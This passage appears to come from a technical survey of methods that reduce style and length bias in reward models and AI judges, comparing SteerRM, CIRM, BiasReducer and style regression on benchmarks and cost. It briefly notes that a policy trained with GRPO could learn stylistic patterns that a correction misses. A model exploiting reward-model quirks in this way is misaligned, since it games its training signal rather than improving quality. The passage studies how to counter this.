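The edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, and by 18.0 on a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice. Retraining the same models with an established method raised it by 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8 points, respectively. The 18.0-point gain took accuracy from 32.8% to only 50.8%, about the same as guessing. All three tests concentrate on biased comparisons, so they don't show whether the edits reduce accuracy on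 pairs where style and quality agree.

BiasReducer's results also weaken the case for SteerRM's direct use of an autoencoder's features. Liu, Miao and colleagues gained only 0.5 points on the hard pairs when they edited the weights along the direction their decoder associates with an attribute, compared with 6.2 points from a single edit along the covariance. Being able to recognize an attribute is evidently not enough to know how the reward depends on it.

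When trained using GRPO with an edited reward model, Qwen3-4B wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 with the original reward model and 274 before training. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers' quality slightly higher with the edited reward model, at 4.5 out of 10 instead of 4.3. These measures don't include markdown, so they don't show whether the policy also used fewer headings and lists.

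| | SteerRM | CIRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 500 matched pairs | 500 labeled pairs | about 80,000 labeled pairs, plus rewrites |
| What changes | 10 autoencoder features | 1,900 or 21,500 neurons | the final weights |
| Change on hard pairs | +7.3 points (six models) | +1.9 and −0.8 points (two models) | +8.3 points (five models) |

The studies used different reward models, so the last row isn't a direct contest.

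### Access and cost

Many developers use a closed judge, a model they can query but not open. That rules out most of these methods:

| Method | Works on a closed grader | Gives a reward for each response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style regression | yes | no | many comparisons |
| Length penalty | yes, if it returns a score | yes | choosing the penalty |
| Two-head model | no | yes | a full training run |
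| SteerRM | no | yes | slower scoring |
| CIRM | no | yes | a search over neuron counts |
| BiasReducer | no | yes | labeled data and rewrites |

Style regression is the easiest way to correct a ranking, because it reuses verdicts the developer already has. It can't supply a training reward, because it estimates a single strength, β, for each system. Eight responses from the same policy would all get the same reward, so GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. A developer could subtract the estimated style effect, γz, from a judge's log-odds for each pair of responses, but γ is an average over past comparisons and may not fit the responses the policy writes later. The policy could also learn a stylistic pattern that the regression doesn't include.

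The other methods change or replace the score of each response, so they can correct both a ranking and a training reward. SteerRM needs autoencoders trained on the same base model, and these exist for only some model families. If its ten features lie in three layers, translating the model's internal state into features adds about 20% to the computation needed for scoring with an 8-billion-parameter model. CIRM adds almost no computation during scoring, and BiasReducer adds none because the edited weights are the same size as the originals. But BiasReducer needs a final layer that turns the internal state into a reward, so it doesn't apply to a judge that writes its verdict as text, even one with open weights.
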